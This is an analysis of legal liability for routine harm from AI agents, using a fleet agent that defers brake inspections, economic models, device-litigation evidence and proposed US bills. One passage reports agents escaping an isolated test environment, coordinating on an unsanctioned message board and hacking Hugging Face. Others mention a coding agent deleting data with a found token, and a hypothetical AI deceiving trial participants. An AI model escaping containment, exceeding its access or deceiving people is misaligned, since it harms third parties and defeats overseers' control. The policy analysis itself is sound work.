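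| Strict liability | Inspect on time and pay $20 million for crashes | $4 million | $10 million |

Without liability, the carrier would lose $2 million a year in savings by using the selective agent. An ordinary negligence rule doesn't change that, because each victim can show only a one-in-three chance that a deferral caused the crash.

Proportional damages make the present agent unprofitable. The selective agent would then be worth the full $6 million it saves, because its deferrals are not negligent under Hand's test. Each deferral saves $40 and adds about $13 of expected harm. Under strict liability, the carrier would pay for the 0.4 crashes that remain, which would reduce the gain to $4 million.

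Strict liability is therefore the only rule in the table that makes both improvements financially worthwhile. But proportional damages would give a carrier enough reason to want an agent that can tell dangerous deferrals from safe ones, and courts could award them without abandoning negligence.

### When the developer and the carrier can both reduce the risk

The table shows what the carrier would pay, but the developer may be the company that has to do the work. If the carrier spends x on care and the developer spends y, society wants the lowest value of

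x + y + p(x, y) × L

Many economic studies of AI liability try to identify the party that can avoid the harm most cheaply. According to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), these studies tend to choose the developer and conclude that it should bear more of the liability. Shavell points out that this approach assumes either party could prevent the accident alone. That isn't true in the brake agent case. The carrier knows which trucks work in the mountains, while the developer can change how the model treats dangers that nobody mentioned to it.

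Splitting the damages can leave each company with too little reason to prevent harm. If better training would cost the developer $600,000 a year and prevent $1 million of harm, a developer that pays a third of all damages would save only about $333,000, so it won't pay for the training. In theory, a negligence rule solves this by setting a standard for each company, since neither wants to be the one that fell short, but a court would have to know how much alignment work is enough.

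The companies could also solve the problem by contract. The training would save the carrier about $667,000, so it could pay the developer an extra $300,000 a year and both would gain. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) models this kind of bargaining. One provider sells an AI model to several competing firms, and both sides can pay for safety training. The provider's training helps every customer but suits each firm's task less well than the firm's own training does. Accidents cost the firms money, and the provider gains from safety only through the fees it can charge.

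In this model, firms spend less on safety when the provider spends more, but the total never falls. The provider may still spend too little, because it has to share the benefit with its customers. If customers pay by subscription and the provider has half the bargaining power, it acts as though safety were worth half its real value to them.

Tsoy also finds that shifting existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider charges its customers for the extra risk. Adding new liability makes safety training more valuable, but it also makes the whole business less profitable, which leaves less reason to invest in training. The first effect is stronger if training can prevent most of the accidents that the companies would have to pay for.

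This suggests that whether the motorist is compensated at all matters more than whether the carrier or the developer pays. Making the developer pay what the carrier now pays might do little for alignment, while letting victims recover losses they now bear themselves could do much more. But Tsoy's model leaves out some obstacles in the brake example. A carrier near bankruptcy would not pay extra to avoid damages it could never afford. A solvent carrier might not pay extra either, because it can't easily tell before buying which model will detect a danger that the instructions don't mention.

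### Why a simple limit may be a better buy than research

The carrier could make its current agent selective by adding one rule to the software's settings. The change would cost almost nothing and, under strict liability, would be worth $4 million a year. Liability would then have made the roads safer without leading the carrier to fund any alignment research.

A rule like that covers only the dangers someone thought to list. The carrier might forget to include drivers' complaints, a manufacturer's recall or a week of heavy snow. A model that gave weight to other road users without being told to could deal with all of these. Only the developer can train such a model. The same training might also stop a property company's agent from leaving pavements icy to save overtime, so companies in many industries would have a reason to pay for that training. This is probably the best argument that liability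 for routine harm would promote alignment.

The developer would still find it hard to collect all that value. Trout says AI companies do too little safety research because they pay most of the cost in advance and much of the benefit goes to others. If the developer published its method, rivals could use it without paying.

The developer could also decide that the business isn't worth the risk. Suppose it earns $300,000 a year from the integrator, as in the earlier contract example, and courts hold it 10 percent responsible for each crash. A single crash would cost it $500,000. Banning the use of its model for vehicle maintenance would be cheaper than making the model safe for that use.

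In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) expects liability to make developers improve some systems and withdraw others. The essay discusses a German ruling that made Google liable for its AI search summaries, which tests had found to contain mistakes about 10 percent of the time. Schneier would welcome a rule that forced Google to improve the system until harmful errors were very rare, but thinks liability could also make many current uses of agents commercially unviable. Google has a strong reason to improve its summaries because it can't easily give up search, whereas a developer that sells one model to thousands of businesses could stop serving one industry, such as trucking, instead of improving the model.

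### When courts judge a developer by what others do

Negligence can also discourage new methods if courts rely too much on custom. Parchomovsky and Stein (2008), in *Torts and Innovation*, argue that judging defendants by customary technology "taxes innovators and subsidizes replicators". A developer that used the same safety training as its rivals could cite their practice as evidence of reasonable care, while one that tried something better would have to defend an unfamiliar method after any accident, even if the method had prevented many others.

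The argument is weaker under Hand's account of negligence, since *The T.J. Hooper* allows a court to find a whole industry careless. But judges and juries still need something to compare a developer with, and its competitors are the obvious choice. AI companies also change their methods every few months, so their custom may be hard to identify.

*Torts v. Technology* (2016) argues the opposite, that American tort law is fairly lenient toward innovators. It lets them avoid ruinous liability for risks of a new technology that nobody could have known about. This may be good for innovation in general, but it isn't obviously good for safety research, because a developer that doesn't have to pay for unknowable dangers has less reason to find out about them.

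### Weil's case for strict liability

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for using liability to make AI developers invest in safety, because they create risks that other people bear. Governments often tax such harms, as they might tax carbon emissions, but nobody can measure how much risk each of a developer's decisions adds. It is easier to wait for an injury and trace it to a particular system. Weil favours strict liability because courts would not have to decide how a careful AI developer behaves, and because a negligence rule would require only well-established precautions. Since nobody knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, Weil thinks the law should reward companies for finding out how.

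Weil adds punitive damages for risks so large that no company could pay for them. In the example, an AI system that runs a clinical trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as compensation. No court could collect $1 trillion after the catastrophe, so Weil would have courts award damages for the risk when a smaller accident reveals it.

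The punitive award in this example is 200 times the compensation. Weil accepts that courts are reluctant to allow such multiples and that punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness. The calculation also depends on the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can estimate well. If it were 0.02 percent, the award would fall to $200 million. Weil replies that regulators face the same uncertainty and would have to make their estimate before anything had gone wrong.

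Weil was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who had argued in Lawfare that tort law should mainly fill gaps until governments regulate AI directly. According to Weil, they worried that tort law couldn't handle very large harms, that strict liability would hinder innovation, that courts would move too slowly, and that overconfident developers would ignore the threat of lawsuits. To address the last two concerns, Weil proposes legislation that would announce the rules in advance and require more insurance for more dangerous models. This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the plan depend on legislatures as much as on courts.

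Dean Ball is more sceptical, arguing in Hyperdimensional that liability only weakly encourages companies to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to ignore losses that extreme. But in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he considers tort law reasonably suited to harms from the use of AI across the economy, and weakest as a way to govern how companies develop frontier models. On that view, a brake crash is the kind of harm courts can handle, though the resulting lawsuits might have little influence on how developers train their models.

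Of Weil's two proposals, punitive damages would add little in the brake case, because the deferrals carry no risk of a catastrophe. Strict liability would matter a great deal, but *Your AI Breaks It?* bases it on the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. A judge might apply that rule to the development of the most powerful models, but it would be much harder to argue that it covers software that schedules repairs.

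*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) also suggests funding research directly, by paying part of any punitive damages into an AI safety fund. Weil accepts that alignment research is partly a public good, which companies will underfund even if they have to pay for the harm they cause, and supports prizes and other subsidies for it.

### Whether liability discourages companies from looking for failures

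A company that studies its own failures may create the evidence its victims need. If the carrier's records showed how the risk differed by load and route, people harmed by loaded trucks on mountain routes could use the 62 percent probability calculated earlier to prove causation. About 2.6 victims a year could then recover $13 million in total. A carrier that did the study and acted on it would give up $2 million a year in savings and might also have to pay for earlier crashes, while a carrier that never did the study would keep its $8 million.

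Developers face a similar choice when they test their models for tendencies that customers haven't noticed. An internal report that a model often ignores drivers' complaints would help engineers fix the model, but it would also be strong evidence for the motorist's case.

Strict liability reduces this problem because the company pays whether or not it knew about the danger. It therefore loses less by finding out, and can use the knowledge to prevent the next accident. Punitive damages bring part of the problem back if they depend on proof that the company knew. Weil's proposal to drop the malice requirement for these damages would help.

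Lawsuits can also push research towards the harms that are easiest to attribute. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports on a suit over attacks by OpenAI's agents. When an agent breaks into a company's systems, there is an obvious victim and suspect, which isn't the case when an agent makes brake failures slightly more common. A developer that chose its research projects based on the lawsuits it expected would therefore work on hacking first. That may well be the right priority, because hacking could be more dangerous, but it would do little about harm that only shows up in statistics.

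In a comment on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agreed that companies might work hard to eliminate the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the catastrophic risk behind them. Weil would base punitive damages on how closely an accident is linked to that risk, so that a company would save the most money by fixing problems that could also cause a catastrophe.

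### What happened when suppliers of implant materials faced lawsuits

The best evidence on these questions comes from medical devices. In one episode, the position of large companies that sold general-purpose materials to many small manufacturers closely resembled that of an AI developer. It began with jaw implants that Vitek made with DuPont's Teflon. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont, whose defence succeeded but was expensive. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants were also sued.

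In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) studied how this affected other implants, such as heart valves and replacement joints. They compared American patents for implant technologies with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. The two groups followed similar trends until 1990, after which implant patenting fell by 36 percent relative to other devices. American firms also cut back more than foreign ones, which had better access to foreign suppliers, so a general loss of interest in implants is unlikely to explain the fall.

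The suppliers had stopped selling to implant makers. Galasso and Luo reproduce a January 1993 letter in which DuPont wrote to these customers about the "unpredictable and excessive costs" of doing business with them. Implants were a small part of the suppliers' business, so the suppliers' own patenting did not fall noticeably. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers that took no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but they did not weigh it against the injuries those devices might have caused.

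They suggest that the same could happen in AI, where start-ups also depend on large suppliers. The comparison is imperfect because DuPont had no obvious way to make Vitek's implants safer, whereas an AI developer can retrain its model. Selling agents to companies is also a much larger part of an AI developer's business than implants were of DuPont's, so the developer is unlikely to stop altogether. It could still refuse uses that bring in little money and carry a high risk of injury, which may include maintenance scheduling for trucks.

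### What happened when device makers were sued themselves

Lawsuits against the makers of defective products seem to have had better results. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a major group of lawsuits, about seven years on average, it was about 40 percent less likely to apply for approval of a new product of the same type. Competitors that made similar devices also slowed down, but by less. The effect did not spread to other types of device, and it ended soon after the litigation did.

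The companies' patenting did not slow. The devices they introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer, judging by reports of deaths and injuries, and more of their patents concerned safety. This is the nearest thing to evidence that liability leads companies to do safety research. Two earlier studies that Galasso and Luo describe are consistent with it. In the 1980s, large American companies that paid more for liability insurance tended to spend more on research. And when states reduced doctors' malpractice liability, medical device patenting fell, apparently because doctors had less use for safer equipment.

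This last finding is relevant to alignment because the doctors, like the carrier, use technology they don't make, yet their liability seems to have affected what manufacturers invented. If the parallel holds, making deployers pay for routine harm could increase demand for better-aligned models even if nobody sued a developer.

The 2024 study also supports the worry about hidden failures. For about 20 years, the US Food and Drug Administration collected some reports of device failures in a database that it kept from the public. Galasso and Luo found that the availability of public failure reports substantially affected the likelihood of lawsuits. Companies therefore have a financial reason to keep failures out of public view. The study also notes that lawyers advise companies to be careful about redesigning a product during litigation, because the change may suggest that the old design was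 defective. A developer might delay retraining a faulty model for the same reason.

All of this evidence has a limitation when applied to routine decisions by AI agents. A patient whose implant fails usually knows which device it was, and doctors can often examine it. The motorist can't see that an agent postponed an inspection. Device makers may have improved safety because lawsuits reliably followed failures, and lawsuits might not follow fleet software failures as reliably.

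### What is known about AI companies

There is very little direct evidence about AI developers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* is a theoretical model, and its predictions about liability still need testing against what companies do. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that AI companies' research concentrates on theoretical risks and neglects harms from products already in use. It cites lawsuits as signs of this neglect, including nearly 30 over copyright and others over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. It says that companies have responded with minimal or even counterproductive changes.

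This suggests that lawsuits had done little to redirect research by early 2025, but it can't show what companies would have done without them. Many of the cases were recent, and courts had not yet decided whether developers were liable. Research also takes time, so an effect might appear only after several large judgments.

Developers tell investors that liability is a concern. Kovacs reports, for example, that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. The warning shows that Anthropic's lawyers take liability for agents seriously, but it is weak evidence that liability has changed the budget for alignment research. Companies that sell shares have to describe their main risks, and they tend to do so broadly because investors may sue over an omitted risk.

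Better evidence would be hard to collect. Developers don't report alignment spending in a form that outsiders can compare, and it isn't clear what should count, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. Changes in the law offer some chance of a natural experiment, since California barred the autonomy defence in January 2026 and the EU's new product rules apply from December. But a developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so researchers can't simply compare its safety in California and Texas, as they compared medical patents between states. They might learn more from companies that use agents. A carrier, for example, can set different limits in different places, and researchers could use its brake records to check whether those limits worked.

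## Which proposed laws would cover routine harm?

Several proposed American laws would change who pays when an AI system causes harm. A 2025 Senate bill and a model bill for state legislatures clearly cover a single injury like the motorist's. Other proposals cover only hacking, tools that professionals use, or disasters, partly because AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during much of 2026.

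### How hacking came to dominate the debate

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the evaluation group METR found that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them had carried out the attack. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists later disclosures of an intrusion by OpenAI's agents into an Australian government portal, four cases involving Anthropic's Claude, and hacks of three companies by Google's Gemini. OpenAI now faces the lawsuit that Kovacs described, over its agents' attacks.

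A hacked company may know exactly whose agents were responsible, as Hugging Face does. But its losses may be purely financial, which makes a negligence claim harder, and hacking laws often require proof that somebody intended the intrusion. The motorist has a physical injury and has to prove carelessness rather than intent, but can't easily show that the agent's decision caused the crash. A law that removed the need to prove intent would therefore help the hacked company but not the motorist.

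According to Stanciuc's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026), the Trump administration would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules. On 29 September, the White House announced that AI executives had signed safety commitments, which President Trump called "morally binding". As quoted in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), the document makes every company responsible for developing its own technology safely. Eastland expects the administration's approach to cause disputes over which company pays.

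The best argument for this approach is that tort law already covers injuries of any size, and Congress doesn't have to predict how the technology will develop. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations. But he also warned that hacking laws may fail where no person meant to commit a crime, and urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm proposed strict liability for deaths and serious injuries tied to an AI-related cyber incident. That would not cover the motorist, because the crash involved no cyber incident.

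*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) also finds that existing law has no clear answer to such hacks. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. These concerns are reasonable, but in the brake example existing law already applies to the carrier, and the main obstacle is proving causation.

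### Bills about agents that misbehave

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to hold companies liable for hacking by AI agents. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a news report from Taiwan. Operators would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would face the same liability if they knew or should have known their agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions.

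Most civil claims under the present act require a loss of at least $5,000, which is a low threshold, but the loss has to come from hacking. The motorist would have no claim, because the fleet agent had permission to change the inspection schedule. PocketOS might have a stronger case, because the coding agent deleted the company's data with a token it had found in an unrelated file.

The bill would close a legal gap, since a company could no longer escape a hacking charge merely because no employee intended the attack. But it would also give developers even more reason to prioritize preventing hacking over preventing routine harm.

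On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which has a potentially wider reach. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The motorist is a third party, and Trahan's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, refers to harms caused by agents without limiting them to hacking. Much could depend on what counts as misconduct. If developers had to pay even when they had taken reasonable care, the motorist would not have to prove what careful training looks like. But if the law applied only when an agent did something it wasn't supposed to do, an authorised deferral might not qualify.

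The SAFE AI Act, another discussion draft, raises the same difficulty. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This rule fits an agent that escapes from a test very well, but it fits the fleet agent less well because the carrier wanted that agent to postpone inspections, even though nobody wanted the crashes. The rule would help victims because they would not have to explain why a model had behaved strangely. However, developers could protect themselves by describing a model's intended behaviour as broadly as possible.

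Concern about disasters has also influenced the debate. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee announced a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks on the day Trahan released the CLAIM draft.

### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) is the federal bill that most clearly covers routine harm. Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2025, before these incidents. It would create a federal claim for physical injury, property damage, financial loss and some psychological harm, with no minimum amount. Its definition of AI includes ordinary algorithms that help make decisions, so it would cover even an old scheduling program that generates no text.

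Under the bill, a developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about its product. It would also be strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product, even if it had taken every possible care and the victim had bought nothing from it. The bill's broad definition of a developer includes both the company that trained the model and the integrator that built the fleet software.

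To prove careless design, the motorist would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative existed. The selective agent, which never defers inspections for loaded mountain trucks, is a good candidate for that alternative. The bill doesn't clearly apply the same requirement to the strict liability claim, so the motorist's lawyers could argue that they don't have to prove an alternative for that claim.

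The carrier would face much less risk of liability. A deployer such as the carrier would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the product or intentionally misused it, and the carrier did neither by choosing "minimise cost" from the integrator's menu. If the motorist sued both companies under the act, the court would have to dismiss the carrier from the case if it asked, as long as the integrator was in court and able to pay. If the integrator was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the carrier might have to pay what the integrator would have owed.

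This arrangement has a reasonable basis because the integrator can improve the software for all its customers at once, and most carriers can't test a model. The motorist would also be better protected if the integrator were insolvent. But this carrier set the objective, had the brake records and kept the $8 million, so it doesn't seem to deserve special protection.

The motorist could probably still sue the carrier for negligence under state law. The sponsors' summary, the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, explains that the bill would override state law only where the two conflict. The carrier might argue that a state claim defeats the purpose of letting it out of the federal case, and a court would have to decide.

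The bill would also stop developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with deployers. In the earlier example, a $600,000 cap prevented the carrier from recovering the integrator's full $1.65 million share. Under the bill, a court might refuse to enforce that cap, but it would first have to decide whether a limit of one year's fees is unreasonable.

The motorist would still have to prove that the deferral caused the crash. The bill lets a court infer a defect without proof of the exact fault, but only for accidents that ordinarily result from a product defect. Most brake failures in the example are unrelated to the scheduling software, so the inference would probably not help the motorist.

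### The Future of Life Institute's model bills

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, has written two bills for states to adopt, and they treat routine harm very differently.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) sets no minimum level of harm. It would classify frontier AI models as products, and it defines them as general-purpose models that could kill or seriously injure people if they ran without meaningful human control. A model built and used only for one narrow task would not count. The developer, integrator and carrier of a defective frontier model could be jointly liable if each one's conduct was a proximate cause of the harm.

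When deciding whether the model was defective, a court would consider whether a person could understand and overrule it in time to prevent the harm. A control that nobody could realistically use would not be enough to protect the defendants. This would help the motorist, because the maintenance manager approves 800 deferrals a day and could not realistically check each one. The developer would also have to keep test results and behaviour logs for at least six years. If it could not produce them, the court could assume they would have supported a finding of defect.

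The bill's main limitation is that it applies only if the model itself is defective. If a sound model followed a badly chosen objective, the fault would lie in the fleet software or the carrier's settings, and the motorist would have to rely on other state law. The bill would void contracts that make customers indemnify the developer, but it doesn't mention a carrier's promise to indemnify an integrator, so the carrier could still have to pay the integrator's share.

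Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make developers strictly liable, so victims would not need to prove a defect. It would apply once harm reaches 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Integrators and deployers would be exempt. A single truck crash would fall far below these thresholds, but the bill would add together the deaths and injuries that one developer's models cause over any 12 months.

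If 50 fleets like the carrier's all used agents built on the same model, and each extra crash killed one person, the agents' deferrals would cause 100 deaths a year. Those deaths would count as a catastrophe under the bill, even though no fleet operator had noticed anything unusual. Adding up the deaths across fleets is a better way to measure the danger than looking at one deferral at a time.

The families would still struggle to prove which of the 300 brake-failure crashes across the 50 fleets resulted from the deferrals. The threshold also means that a developer whose models caused 99 deaths would owe nothing under this bill, which creates an odd incentive. Supporters could reply that strict liability is a heavy burden and should apply only to the largest harms, which few victims or small companies could bear.

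### The RISE Act

Unlike the other bills, the RISE Act would reduce developers' liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. Senate as *S. 2081* in June 2025. It would protect a developer from claims over AI errors when a "learned professional" used its product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish information about the model's training data, testing, limitations and intended behaviour, and update it within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure. The bill would not protect a developer that had been reckless.

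The bill sets no minimum level of harm because it limits claims instead of creating them. Its findings mention healthcare, law and finance, so a maintenance manager who schedules an employer's own trucks seems to fall outside it. The motorist could then still sue the developer, but the claim would be no easier to prove. If the carrier had instead hired an outside engineer who used an AI tool to set inspection intervals, the bill might prevent the motorist from suing the tool's developer, because the immunity is not limited to claims by clients.

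The argument for the bill is that professionals can use a tool sensibly only if they know its limitations. But if Selbst is right that professionals who know the limitations often still can't tell which recommendation is wrong, a patient could lose the claim against the developer and have no good claim against the doctor either.

### Where the proposals stand

None of these proposals is law. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and Murphy have introduced their bill, but LaCasse described it a day later as still planned. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when its unfinished bills lapse. Durbin is retiring at the same time, so the AI LEAD Act will need a new Democratic sponsor.

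| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Harm covered | Who might pay the motorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill | Any injury, if other conditions are met | Integrator or developer, with the carrier as a substitute |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Model state bill | Any harm from a defective frontier model | Developer, integrator and carrier |
| AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act | Model state bill | Catastrophes, including yearly totals | Developer, if the total is high enough |
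| CLAIM Act | House discussion draft | Harm to third parties from agents | Developer, depending on the wording |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Harm to third parties from unintended actions | Developer, depending on the wording |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced by two senators | Hacking | Nobody |
| RISE Act | Senate bill | None, since it only grants immunity | Nobody under the bill itself |

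Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act of March 2026 also has wide coverage. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg describes it as a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that would override state AI rules. Its product liability terms resemble those of the AI LEAD Act and cover physical injury. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a later Senate draft would also override state AI laws and would impose a duty of care on AI companies.

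Such drafts could therefore remove some protections while adding others. California's ban on the autonomy defence is clearly a state AI law, but ordinary negligence law is not specifically about AI. As *Montgomery* showed for freight brokers, the wording of a preemption clause can determine whether an injured person has a claim.

The EU's new product rules sometimes presume that a defect caused the harm, but neither the AI LEAD Act nor the institute's two bills would. A motorist whose only evidence is the fleet averages could therefore still show only a one-in-three chance that a defect caused the harm.

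### Paying victims from a no-fault fund

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a 2025 report, discusses two alternatives to lawsuits based on fault. One is a no-fault compensation fund, which pays injured people whether or not anyone was careless. New Zealand has had such a scheme for accidents since 1974, and in return bars most lawsuits for compensation. The United States has a narrower one for vaccine injuries. If a listed injury appears within a set time after vaccination, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it unless there is evidence of another cause.

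A similar rule could presume causation whenever brakes failed during a deferral. All six victims would receive compensation, at a total cost of $30 million a year, and none would need an expert to examine the agent. The strongest argument for a fund is that victims would not have to prove causation, which the motorist cannot do in court.

The main argument against a fund is that it can leave companies with little reason to prevent accidents. If every carrier paid the same levy per truck, this carrier would still save $8 million by deferring inspections. A levy of $50 per deferral would match the average harm and make the present policy unprofitable. But it would also discourage the 150,000 deferrals outside the loaded mountain group, each of which saves $40 and adds only about $13 of expected harm. The best levy would be about $13 for those deferrals and $160 for loaded mountain trucks, but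 the fund would need detailed brake records to set it.

A fund limited to AI would also have to establish that an AI system made the decision. Someone with the same injury would get nothing if a human planner had made the deferral. A fund for all truck crashes caused by equipment failure would avoid this. So would a rule like Britain's for self-driving vehicles, under which the vehicle's insurer pays first.

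### Immunity in exchange for audits

The report's other alternative is to protect companies from some claims if they pass an independent audit. In one version, Dean Ball's 2025 framework for private governance, governments would authorise private bodies to certify AI developers that opt in. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models.

Such a bargain could encourage companies to look for failures that they now have a financial reason not to find. An integrator might let auditors compare brake wear after late and punctual inspections if the results would help it qualify for protection rather than help the next person to sue it. An audit would also be more reliable than the RISE Act's disclosures, which developers would write themselves.

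But a poor audit could leave victims worse off than no audit. An auditor who followed 10,000 deferrals would expect 0.3 brake-failure crashes instead of 0.2, and would probably see none. If the agent passed the audit as a result, the integrator would be immune while its software kept causing two extra crashes a year. The motorist could still sue the carrier, but would have nobody else to claim from if the carrier couldn't pay.

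Legislators could reduce this risk by treating certification only as evidence of reasonable care that a victim could rebut, or by protecting certified companies from punitive damages but not from compensation. They could also combine immunity with a compensation fund. Congress did something similar for vaccines, giving manufacturers substantial protection from lawsuits and taxing each dose to pay for compensation. With a fund, the motorist would be paid even if the audit had missed the fault, but might never learn why the inspection was late unless the fund had the power to investigate.
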